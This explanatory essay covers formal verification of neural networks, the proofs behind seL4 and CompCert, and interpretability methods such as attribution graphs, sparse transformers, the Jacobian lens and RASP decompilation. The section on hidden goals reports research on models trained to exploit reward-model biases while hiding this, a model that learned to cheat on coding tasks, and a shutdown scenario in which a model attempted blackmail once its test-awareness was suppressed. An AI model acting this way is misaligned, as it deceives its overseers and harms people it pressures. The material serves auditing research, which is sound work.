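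In 2025 the main track had 16 benchmarks, and α,β-CROWN won, settling 2,575 questions. The benchmarks changed between the two years, so it is hard to say how much verifiers improved. The leading tools in both years used linear bounds with branch and bound and ran on graphics chips.

The format for writing properties improved more clearly. The old format couldn't express a property that involves two runs of the same network, so engineers had to build a special network to check, for example, that gender never affects a loan decision. The format introduced in 2026 can express such properties directly.

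### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Most verifiers reason about networks as if computers used exact real numbers. A proof of this kind can fail for the network that actually runs. For example:

```
y = ReLU(x + 100000000) - 100000000
```

If x is a real number between 0 and 6, y equals x, so it never exceeds 6. But near 100 million, 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart. A computer that uses them rounds 100,000,006 to 100,000,008, so it outputs 8 when x is 6.

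Trained networks rarely have such extreme weights, and their rounding errors are usually tiny. The errors matter when an output is very close to a limit, and the search for counterexamples targets inputs that produce such outputs. The verifier's own calculations also involve rounding, so the limits it computes may be slightly too tight. It can avoid this by always rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. According to its developers, the verification tool PyRAT handles rounding soundly on ordinary processors.

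In 2025 the organisers found that some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the tools twice, once strictly and once allowing an error of 0.000001. The allowance raised the number of incorrect answers from 55 to 437 for SobolBox and from 0 to 19 for NNV, because accepting more counterexamples meant that many claims of proof were counted as mistakes. Some of these claims may have been right, since the allowance can make a true property count as false.

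The rules for 2026 deal with borderline counterexamples as follows:

1. The input has to lie exactly within the range that the property allows.
2. The organisers run the network on this input with a fixed version of standard software.
3. If the output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and refutes any claim of proof.
4. If the output misses by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the counterexample doesn't refute anyone's proof.

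Two tools can therefore both get full points for opposite answers to the same question. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise and accept that borderline cases have no answer that holds on every machine.

An engineer who needs a guarantee for the deployed network can prove a stricter limit than necessary. If rounding never adds more than 0.01, proving that y stays below 0.99 guarantees that it stays below 1. But on a busy server the order of the additions can vary, so the 0.01 bound has to hold for every order that might occur.

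### Running out of memory

Memory, like time, limits verification. In one test by Vorobyov and Ilyushin, a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 units had about 4 gigabytes of weights, and calculating linear bounds for a batch of inputs took about 27 gigabytes of memory.

They tried two ways of sharing the work between two graphics chips. The first split both the weights and the bound calculations, which halved the memory needed on each chip. In networks with more layers, however, they used plain intervals for some of the intermediate bounds to avoid constant communication between the chips. The resulting bounds were still sound but much looser, differing from the single-chip bounds by about 2.5 in a four-layer network and about 750 in a six-layer one.

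The second method stores half of the weights on each chip and assembles each layer only while the calculation is using it. It gave exactly the same limits as running on one chip and reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% for wide networks.

However, sharing the weights saved no noticeable memory with branch and bound. The verifier has to store separate slopes for each unit in each case, and it handles thousands of cases at once. For one small network, the weights took up 1.5 megabytes and the slopes about 1.5 gigabytes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the next step is to share the slopes. They tested only two chips, so it isn't clear how well either method would work with hundreds.

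Even the largest network in the competition, VGG16, is small by current standards. The Qwen model that Willison runs on his laptop has about 200 times as many weights as VGG16, and over 350,000 times as many as the transformers that α,β-CROWN struggled with.

### A small box around one image

The most common property in this field is local robustness, which requires a classifier to give an image the same category even if every pixel changes slightly. In the transformer benchmark, each colour value could change by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. A proof covers every image within this limit.

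Such a proof rules out a real kind of failure, in which an attacker changes the network's answer by making invisible changes to a picture. But a new photograph will almost certainly lie outside every box that anyone has checked. Running the verifier on it could show only that small changes wouldn't alter the network's answer, not that the answer is right. The two transformers in the benchmark classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

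Engineers can train networks to make these proofs easier, but this usually makes the networks less accurate. One benchmark in the 2026 competition used networks trained this way. One of them classified 84% of test images, which were small colour photographs, correctly. For changes of up to 2 steps in 255, α,β-CROWN could prove that the category stayed correct throughout the box for 66% of the test images. For a network trained for changes of up to 8 steps, the figures were 57% and 35%.

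Some proofs cover more than a small box of inputs. The ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, which stand for physical quantities such as speed and distance, so engineers can state rules about whole classes of situations. For example, if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" must stay below a set threshold. Another benchmark checks controllers over every state in a bounded range, but its networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 weights and at most six inputs.

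The sentence benchmark comes closest to the concerns people have about chatbots. One of its networks is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The designers generated variations of a sentence with the same meaning and used a language model to turn each one into a list of 30 numbers. They then asked whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box containing these lists. For 662 of the 1,080 boxes, α,β-CROWN found a point where it doesn't, though that point may not correspond to any real sentence. Where the proof succeeded, it covers only the small classifier, not the language model that produced the numbers, and a new way of asking the question may fall outside the box.

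### Why "gives honest answers" is harder to specify

Bollig gives an example of a controller specification which requires that whenever a variable reaches a critical threshold, it soon falls back below that threshold. This rule covers many steps rather than one forward pass, but it is precise because it is stated only in terms of numbers and times.

To formalize the rule that a language model must give honest answers, we could let the inputs be all contexts up to the maximum length. We would also need a test that returns true or false for any context and reply. If "honest" means that everything in the reply is true, the test would have to check claims about medicine, history and the user's own life. If it means that the model doesn't assert anything it believes to be false, we would need a definition of the model's beliefs in terms of its activations, and researchers have not agreed on one.

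Small boxes don't solve the problem either. A slightly darker photograph of a dog is still a photograph of a dog, but no sentence is close to "Take one tablet" in that way, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning and a paraphrase can preserve it without sharing any words.

A symbolic program that answered open questions would have no specification for honesty either, so neural networks are not the cause of this problem. People can prove more about ordinary software partly because they use it for tasks they can define.

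### Proofs built from an explanation

Bound propagation treats every network alike, but a proof could also use an understanding of how a particular network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this with small transformers trained to output the largest of several numbers. This task has a complete specification, so they could prove a lower limit on each network's accuracy over all possible inputs.

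Trying every input also gives a proof, but it takes much more computation as the sequences get longer. There are about 16.8 million sequences of four numbers from 0 to 63, and each additional number multiplies that by 64. The researchers found that the attention layer concentrates on the largest number and copies it to the output. A proof can use this by calculating the most attention the smaller numbers could receive and the most they could then change the scores. These calculations involve a few numbers at a time, so there is no need to check every sequence.

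Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and explanations that matched the network more closely gave better guarantees. But shortening a proof usually weakened its guarantee. The main obstacle was small irregularities in the weights that the explanation didn't cover. A proof has to use the worst case for each irregularity and add these up, as if they all pushed towards the wrong answer at once, although in practice they mostly cancel out.

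Two later papers extended the approach to other small networks. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues studied networks that add numbers using angles. They found that the ReLU units approximate an integral as a sum of rectangles, which makes it possible to bound the whole layer's errors without checking every input.

*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2025) proves minimum accuracies for networks that learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects. The proof took about a third as long as trying all 14,400 pairs, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Explanations from earlier papers gave no useful guarantee for the same networks, although they had seemed convincing. Compact proofs are therefore a demanding test of an explanation, even when trying every input is practical. Nobody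 has produced such a proof for a large language model, and for most of what these models do, there is no complete specification that they could be proved to meet.

### A kernel and a compiler

The best-known proofs about ordinary software concern seL4, an operating-system kernel (the part that controls memory and keeps programs apart), and CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C. The figures in the table come from *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) and *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* (Leroy, 2009).

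| | seL4 | CompCert |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly | about 5,900 lines |
| Proof | about 200,000 lines | about 32,000 lines |
| Effort | about 20 person-years for the proof | about 3 person-years in total |
| Property | The C code does only what the specification allows | The compiled program does only what the source program allows |
| Main assumptions | The compiler, assembly code, start-up code and hardware are correct | The definitions of C and of the processor are right, and so are the unproved parts, such as the assembler |

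These properties are much broader than local robustness. The seL4 proof covers every sequence of requests, of any length, that programs can make to the kernel. CompCert's covers every C program that the compiler accepts and whose behaviour the language defines. People wrote the proofs using proof assistants, which are programs that check each step. Their cores are small, so users trust much less code than they do with a typical network verifier.

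Testing the C code of seL4 found 16 defects. The proof work then found another 144, after students had used the kernel for months and static analysis tools had examined it. The team also made 54 changes just to make the proof easier. This resembles training a network to be easier to verify, but the programmers knew what each line was for and could choose changes that kept the kernel useful.

A proof doesn't protect against faults in whatever it assumes. In 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw that let programs on many Intel processors read kernel memory. The seL4 proof remained valid because it assumed correct hardware, but the developers still had to add a defence. The original proof also assumed a correct compiler. The seL4 group later removed that assumption for some processors by checking the compiled machine code directly.

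*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports tests of CompCert and other C compilers on millions of random programs, which found errors in every compiler. CompCert's errors were in parts that had not been proved correct, such as the code that first processes the source program. In one case, CompCert produced an instruction containing the number -44,432, but the processor allows only 16 bits for that number, which can go no lower than -32,768. The formal description of the processor had left out this limit. After CompCert's developers fixed the early errors, testing it for six years of processor time found no further case in which it compiled a program wrongly.

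Most software has no such proof. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code. At seL4's rate, proving even ten million lines correct would take about 23,000 person-years, although language models that write proofs may reduce that work. Banks, hospitals and payroll departments mostly rely on programs that people have tested and reviewed but never proved correct.

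## What can be read from a network's internals?

People review a program by reading its code and watching it run. A debugger lets a programmer pause payroll software at any line and inspect every variable, such as `hours = 45` or `overtime_rate = 1.5`. If someone's pay is wrong, the programmer steps through the calculation until a value looks wrong, and the mistake is usually in the line that produced it.

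An engineer can pause a network in the same way, but she sees something like "unit 4,011 = 2.7". She can't tell whether 2.7 is too high, because nobody decided what unit 4,011 was for. She has to infer its meaning from the inputs that activate it strongly, then test the inference, usually by changing the activation. Names in programs can mislead (a variable called `total` may hold an average), but the programmer who chose the name normally knew what the value was.

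### More features than units

Studying one unit at a time works for the exclusive-or network but mostly fails for language models, because their units typically respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to superposition. A model has to represent more concepts than it has units, so training spreads each concept over many units. A concept then corresponds to a pattern of activations across the layer, and researchers call such a pattern a feature.

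Here is a way to fit three features into two units, if activations can be negative:

| Active feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 |
| Second | -0.5 | 0.87 |
| Third | -0.5 | -0.87 |

Neither unit has a meaning of its own, but one can still work out which feature is active by multiplying the two activations by the numbers in each feature's row and adding the results. If only the first feature is active, this gives 1 for the first row and -0.5 for the other two, and a ReLU then sets the negative values to 0. If all three features are equally active, their contributions cancel and both activations are 0, as if no feature were active. The scheme therefore works only if few features are active at once, which is plausible for text because few sentences are about both cricket and tax law.

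In practice, nobody knows the patterns in advance. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that researchers train to find them. It approximates a layer's activations x as

x ≈ b + f1·d1 + f2·d2 + f3·d3 + ...

where b is a constant, each d is the pattern for one feature, and each f is how active that feature is, which is 0 or more. The autoencoder usually has many more features than the layer has units, but it should need only a few of them for any one input. In the simplest version, training therefore minimises

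(length of the error in x)² + λ·(f1 + f2 + f3 + ...)

The first part is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty whose strength λ the researchers choose.

Suppose the autoencoder has already found the three patterns above, b is 0, and the first two features are active with strength 1. Then x is (0.5, 0.87). Setting f1 and f2 to 1 reproduces x exactly, and with λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.2. But setting both to 0.9 gives a loss of 0.19, the lowest possible, so the autoencoder slightly underestimates the features' strengths. With λ = 1, the loss is lowest when every f is 0, as if no feature were active. So what researchers find in an activation depends partly on the λ they choose.

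This loss rewards short descriptions, regardless of meaning. After training, researchers look at the texts on which a feature is most active and write a label, such as "Texas". The label may be wrong. Even if it is right, the rest of the network may not use the feature, in which case the label explains nothing about the output.

### Tracing a single answer

Ameisen and colleagues use a transcoder to build a replacement model that helps them find out how features produce an output. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to reproduce a layer's output from its input, rather than the input itself. Its features replace the units in all of the network's feed-forward layers (all layers except the attention layers), and each feature can contribute to its own layer and every later one. Training again minimises reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty.

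The replacement is far from perfect. For a test model with 18 layers, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, and the replacement model's most probable next token was the same as the original's on 50% of a varied set of prompts. (Ameisen and colleagues had left out prompts that the original got wrong or found very easy.) They therefore make corrections for each prompt before they draw the diagram, which they call an attribution graph:

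1. Run the original model on the prompt, and record its activations and how much attention each position pays to the others.
2. Run the replacement with the same attention, and add an error term wherever its values differ from the original's. The outputs now match exactly.
3. Draw a node for each active feature, each input token, each error term and each likely output.
4. Draw an arrow from one feature to another with a strength equal to the first one's activation times the weight between them. With attention held fixed, the arrows into a feature add up to its total before the activation function.
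5. Delete the nodes and arrows that have little influence on the output.
6. Group features with similar meanings by hand.

The deletions typically remove nine out of ten nodes and reduce the behaviour that the graph accounts for by about 20%. The remaining graph may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.

The corrected replacement can match the original model's outputs on one prompt and still work differently. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing activations in the original model.

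In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have worked out the state and then its capital, or memorised the whole sentence from its training data.

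The graph contained both kinds of route. On the indirect route, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features. The "Texas" features combined with "capital" features, and with features that promote the name of a capital as the next word, to activate features that promote "Austin". Other arrows ran directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues settled on their labels and groups before intervening in the original model. To suppress a group of features, they set its activations to a negative multiple of their normal values. To replace Texas with California, they ran a prompt about Oakland, noted which features stood for California, and activated those instead.

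| Change | What the model then produced |
|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress "Dallas" | Capitals of other states |
| Suppress "say a capital" | Words that aren't capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Sacramento |

The internal effects also fitted the two-step route. Suppressing "Dallas" lowered the "Texas" features but hardly affected "say a capital". This is good evidence that the model uses that route. No one could have learned this from the output "Austin" alone, because both routes lead to it.

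In a program, the same computation might be `capital[state["Dallas"]]`. That line works the same way for every city in the table, and the program has no second route unless somebody writes one. The graph describes the network's computation for only one sentence. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes in almost every prompt they examined, so someone who understands one route can't assume that it is the only one that matters.

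They estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they say, it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. When the method works, a trained person can often spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and get the overall picture in an hour or two, though checking it takes longer.

The graphs have two built-in gaps. The first is the error terms, which have no arrows leading into them, so a route that starts from one has no explanation. Including them at least shows that something is missing, whereas an explanation that used only the labelled features would look complete. The second gap is attention. A graph can show what information moved from one word to another, but not why the model moved it. When Ameisen and colleagues gave their model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", it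 continued with "DAG", yet the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. They suspect that "National" mainly affects which words the model attends to, which the method takes as given.

The interventions also have a limit. Lindsey and colleagues hold the activations of the earlier layers fixed while they make a change, so some of the effects match the graph automatically. They rely most on changes in the model's final output, because these don't depend on the replacement model.

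### Training a network to be easier to read

Researchers can try to train a network so that it is easier to read, instead of untangling it afterwards. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each table to 0. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A unit with only a few connections can't easily take part in many unrelated jobs.

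They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that still did it well, fixing everything outside the circuit at its average activation. The circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Deleting only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

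The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections, which Gao and colleagues could draw in full. In words, it does this:

```
at each token:
    is_quote   = high if the token opens a string
    quote_type = positive for ", negative for '
at the end of the string:
    find the token where is_quote is high
    copy its quote_type
    close with " if positive, ' if negative
```

The names are Gao and colleagues' interpretation, but every step corresponds to particular weights. Researchers can rarely describe part of a language model so completely.

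A second circuit determines whether the network closes a list with one bracket or two. The circuit averages, over the whole context, a value that is high at opening brackets, and compares the result with a threshold. A programmer would probably keep a counter instead, adding 1 at each opening bracket and subtracting 1 at each closing one.

Anyone who knows this can predict when the network will fail. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1, so a threshold between these values separates nested lists from flat ones. But two opening brackets among 40 tokens give an average of only 0.05, so the network can mistake a long nested list for a flat one. When Gao and colleagues tried long nested lists, the model did close them with a single bracket. They also made it close a flat list with two brackets by putting extra opening brackets in a comment before the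 list. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on the long lists. In this case, reading the network exposed a fault that tests with short lists would have missed, much as reading `return True` exposes the fault in a comparison program.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. Setting more of a model's weights to 0 makes its circuits smaller but the model less capable, if the total number of weights stays the same. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both circuit size and capability, but Gao and colleagues haven't managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They consider it infeasible to train a leading model this way.

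The examples also favour the method. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits to interpret by hand because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The units and channels in the quotation circuit have 41 connections, of which the circuit uses 9. Those in the bracket circuit have 283, not counting some further components, and the researchers doubt that anyone could have traced this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

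To connect their results to ordinary models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's at every stage. If the translation is good, a readable change in the sparse model should have the matching effect in the dense one. They gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark, changed the quotation-type value in the sparse model, and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both experiments used four-layer models, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary.

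*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in several sparse models could be explained individually, which wasn't true of ordinary models. A weight can still belong to many circuits and contribute something different to each, so an explanation that fits one kind of input may be incomplete.

### Words in the middle layers

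In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic presented the Jacobian lens, a way to read ordinary models with less computation, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The last step of a language model turns its final activations into a score for each token. The lens estimates what an activation in a middle layer would contribute to those scores.

The calculation starts by asking how much a small change in the activations at layer L would alter the final activations, at the same position and at later ones. The answer is a table of numbers called a Jacobian, and it differs from one context to another. Gurnee and colleagues average it over 1,000 prompts. If J is the average table, h the activations at layer L and W the weights of the model's last step, the readout is, apart from a rescaling,

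softmax(W·J·h)

This gives a ranked list of the words that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. Averaging removes effects specific to one context, so a word can rank high even if the model isn't about to output it.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears in the model's middle layers, though it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Each word has a direction in the space of activations, so the researchers could swap the amounts of "spider" and "ant" without changing anything else. This changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the intended new answer 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the top entry read from its layers was first 21, then 42 a few layers later, and finally 49.

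The lens's output resembles a debugger's list of variables, but it contains only words, whereas a debugger pairs each name with a value, such as `animal = "spider"`. From a list with "spider", "legs" and "eight", a reader can't tell which is the question, which is an intermediate step and which is the answer. The lens is also limited to concepts with a single-token name, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate entries. In roughly the first third of the layers the lists are mostly noise, and the researchers can't make sense of some of the later ones either.

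The lens can describe only a small part of the activations. Typically about 25 words are active at once, and together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. But this part strongly influences what the model can report. In one test, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They split each concept's activation pattern into the part made of lens words and the rest, then swapped one part at a time with the corresponding part of another concept's pattern. Swapping the lens part put the new concept among the model's five most probable answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest, which contained about 93% of the pattern's variance.

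Much of what the model does doesn't depend on these words. The researchers gave it passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" among these words. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was high on the list in both cases, but it affected only the first response. A reader who saw it there could wrongly conclude that the model was using it to write Spanish, and only the swap reveals the mistake.

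Gurnee and colleagues compare this small set of words to the "global workspace" in a theory of the human brain. Anthropic asked for comments from outside experts, including two of the neuroscientists who developed that theory, and published the comments as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. These comments don't replace replication, and most of the experiments used models whose weights only Anthropic has. Hugging Face's *J-Space* covers a small example that anyone can check, because it uses an open model.

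### Two explanations of one network

An explanation can pass every test and still have a rival that passes them all too. One explanation of the exclusive-or network, on bits, is that its last line, y = h1 - 2*h2, takes the number of ones and subtracts 2 if both inputs are 1:

```
y = count - 2*both
```

But h1 - h2 is 1 when at least one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. In other words, it is `a or b`, while h2 is `a and b`. That gives another:

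```
y = (a or b) - (a and b)
```

Both explanations give the right output for all four pairs of bits. Both also correctly predict the results of interventions. Take the input (1, 1), where h1 is 2 and h2 is 1. According to the first explanation, removing `both` and keeping the count at 2 should give 2, and setting h2 to 0 does give 2. According to the second, removing the "and" and keeping the "or" at 1 should give 1. In the network, that means setting h2 to 0 and h1 to 1, which does give 1. The explanations differ on what the network calculates on the way to its output, and no experiment on bits can distinguish between them.

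This is not limited to small examples. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) reports that Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that the same circuit can fit several high-level algorithms, and several circuits can fit the same algorithm. This holds whether researchers start with a candidate algorithm and look for it in the network, or start with a circuit and try to interpret it.

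Sun and Toneva respond by asking whether two networks have the same explanation, without deciding which explanation is right. They make variants of the first network by altering parts that don't affect the behaviour in question, then compare activations. If the second network is about as similar to the variants as the first network is, the two probably work in the same way.

Sun and Toneva tested this on transformers whose algorithms they knew because they had written them by hand. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted, and Sun and Toneva made 100 variants of each. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, whereas sorting and counting algorithms scored 0.01. The method also separated two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia,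 that earlier researchers had found to use different circuits for the same task. If a small model turns out to work like a large one, researchers could study the small one instead, though they would still face the ambiguity when they tried to explain it.

The ambiguity doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict what the network will do with bits, since either explanation of exclusive-or is enough. It matters more to someone who wants to know, for example, whether a model is helping a user or trying to get a high score from its grader, if both descriptions fit everything the model has done so far. Programs also allow several descriptions, but a programmer can point to the variables in the code to show which quantities the program stores.

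### Looking for hidden goals

Researchers can check whether inspection finds problems that tests would miss by training a model with a known fault and then looking for it. Marks and colleagues (2025) did this with a language model that has a hidden objective. They trained it to believe that reward models, the networks that score a language model's replies during training, have exploitable biases, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. The model caters to these biases and conceals that it does so. The researchers then tested whether teams of auditors could discover the objective, either from the model's behaviour or with access to its internals.

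Because the answer is known, such models are useful for testing new tools. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model with the same kind of goal. When they asked it for the best soup ingredient, it answered "Chocolate". To their surprise, features for reward-model biases were active in every conversation with a user, even those unrelated to the biases. In the graph for the soup answer, however, these features contributed only weakly. Features for recipes had stronger, direct links to "chocolate", so training may also have built in the habit separately. Even so, suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables".

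Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to Marks and colleagues' model at the start of its replies. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 even for questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" In a comparison model without the hidden objective, neither word appeared on any prompt. An older tool, which applies the model's last step directly to the middle layers, showed neither word in the model with the hidden objective.

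They got similar results with a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. They gave it 40 ordinary coding requests, such as writing a function to validate credit-card numbers, and counted words from a fixed list that included "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". These words were common in the cheating model and almost absent from a normal one. But many of them already appeared before the model had practised cheating, when it had only trained on documents that described how to cheat. The words may therefore partly reflect the content of those documents rather than a disposition to cheat.

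In both cases, the researchers knew what they were looking for. An auditor who doesn't know the answer has to pick out "reward" and "bias" from lists of mostly ordinary words like "chat" and "assistant", at many positions and layers. These experiments show that the evidence is present in the activations, but they don't measure how often an auditor would notice it or how often an honest model would produce equally suspicious words.

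An experiment on a normal model gives better evidence that inspection can add to testing. Gurnee and colleagues put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional office, where it read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, which by the 3/n rule puts the blackmail rate for these prompts below about 1.7%. But in 71% of runs the model wrote that the situation was a test, and the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt.

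The researchers then removed the directions for about 30 such words from the middle layers and ran the scenario again. This time the model said in only 3% of runs that it was being tested, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (7%). In most runs it still declined, on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. The clean tests had measured how the model behaves when it treats a situation as fictional, which its actions alone would not have revealed. The altered model isn't the one people use, so 7% is not an estimate of how often the real one would blackmail someone.

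Inspection is much less informative when it finds nothing. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would quite likely miss a dangerous computation, and that finding nothing should change an auditor's mind only slightly. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and uses a tool that detects such goals a quarter of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the tool finds nothing, the probability falls only to about 8%. Gurnee and colleagues add that a model might misbehave in a well-practised way without using the words they can read from its internals, just as it writes Spanish without them.

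Better tools may overcome these limits for faults that arose by accident. Deliberately hidden faults can be harder to find, because it is theoretically possible to plant behaviour in a network that no feasible inspection could detect.

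## Can a trained network be turned into a readable program?

Researchers can try to translate a whole network into a program, which is called decompilation, instead of studying the network piece by piece. The program has to be short enough to read and faithful, meaning that it does what the network does. Translating a program into a network is much easier.

### From program to weights

RASP is a small programming language that Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021 to describe what transformers can compute. A RASP variable holds one value for each position in a text. Some operations act on each value separately. For example, `tokens == "x"` gives 1, 0, 0, 1 for the text "xacx".

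Two other operations move information between positions. The first, `select`, compares every position with every other and produces a table of yes and no. The second, `aggregate`, gives each position the average of the values at the positions it selected. This program uses both:

```
is_x    = (tokens == "x")
earlier = select(indices, indices, <=)
share   = aggregate(earlier, is_x)
```

The variable `indices` numbers the positions, so the second line selects, for each position, that position and everything before it. The third line gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, the share of x's up to each position. RASP can also sort a list that has no repeats. For 30, 10, 20, it counts how many numbers are smaller than each one, which gives 2, 0, 1, and then moves each number to the position given by its count.

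These operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Feed-forward layers change each position separately, and attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) move information between positions. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, used this correspondence to build a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights:

1. Draw the program as a graph with one node for each operation.
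2. List the values that each variable can take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the context length are limited.
3. Turn each operation into a block of weights. An operation on single positions usually becomes a lookup table in a feed-forward layer, and a `select` with its `aggregate` becomes an attention head.
4. Assign the blocks to layers so that each comes after the blocks it depends on.
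5. Give every variable its own group of activations, which no other variable uses.
6. Write out the tables of weights.

The network compiled from the program above has 14 activations at each position. Twelve hold the input, one holds `is_x` and one holds `share`, so each activation has a name.

Compiled networks are useful for testing interpretability tools because the right explanation is known in advance. They can also serve as training data. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) used Tracr to generate many pairs of programs and weights, then trained another network to translate the weights back into RASP.

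Ordinary training, however, doesn't give each variable its own activations. When Lindner and colleagues used gradient descent to compress their compiled networks into fewer activations, the networks dropped unnecessary features and stored less important ones in shared activations. A decompiler that works on compiled weights may therefore fail on trained ones.

### An exact translation that nobody could read

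In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) decompiled transformers they had trained in the normal way. These were small versions of GPT-2 with one to four layers, and each learned a single task, such as sorting a list.

They translated the networks into their own dialect, D-RASP. A D-RASP program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`, which record the token at each position and the position itself. `select` gives each pair of positions a numerical score instead of a yes or no, and `aggregate` uses softmax to turn the scores into weights for an average, as real attention does. A final operation, `project`, turns variables into scores for the next token.

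The translation is possible because the activations at each position are a sum of contributions from the token, the position and the earlier layers. Suppose that the activations are u + v at one position and u' + v' at another. An attention head compares the two positions by multiplying, and the product splits into four parts:

(u + v)(u' + v') = uu' + uv' + vu' + vv'

(In a real network these are lists of numbers, with tables of weights between them, but they split the same way.) Each part becomes one `select` line. If u comes from the token and v from the position, the four lines compare tokens with tokens, tokens with positions, positions with tokens, and positions with positions.

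The obstacle is layer normalisation, which divides the activations by their standard deviation. This number depends on u and v together, so the result no longer splits into a part for u and a part for v. Huang and colleagues replace the standard deviation with a constant. They prove that if this leaves the network's outputs unchanged, a D-RASP program with exactly the same outputs exists and can be calculated directly from the weights. In practice, the replacement usually changes the outputs a little, so they train the constants to keep the change small and then measure it.

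The exact program is far too long to read. Huang and colleagues give a formula for its length, which produces these figures for networks with four attention heads in each layer:

| Layers | Variables | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 56 |
| 2 | 200 | 2,016 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 165,616 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 16,201,616 |

Each of the four heads makes a new version of every existing variable, which multiplies the number of variables by five. The feed-forward layer then doubles that number, under the further simplifying assumption that it handles each variable separately. The number of lines grows even faster, because each head needs a `select` line for every pair of variables. For the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each, the formula gives about 6 × 10^32 lines.

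This translation preserves the network's outputs but is useless to a reader, like the exact decision trees in an earlier section. However, most of its lines may have almost no effect, in which case deleting them would change the outputs very little.

### From 16 million lines to three

Huang and colleagues find the unnecessary lines by training. They attach a gate to each connection in the network. A closed gate replaces the information that would have passed through it with a constant. Training then minimises

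(difference from the original outputs) + λ·(number of open gates)

where λ controls how strongly the method favours short programs. Since nobody could write out 10^32 lines and then prune them, the method works in stages. It first removes whole connections between heads and layers, then expands what is left into separate variables and prunes again, and finally removes individual `select` lines.

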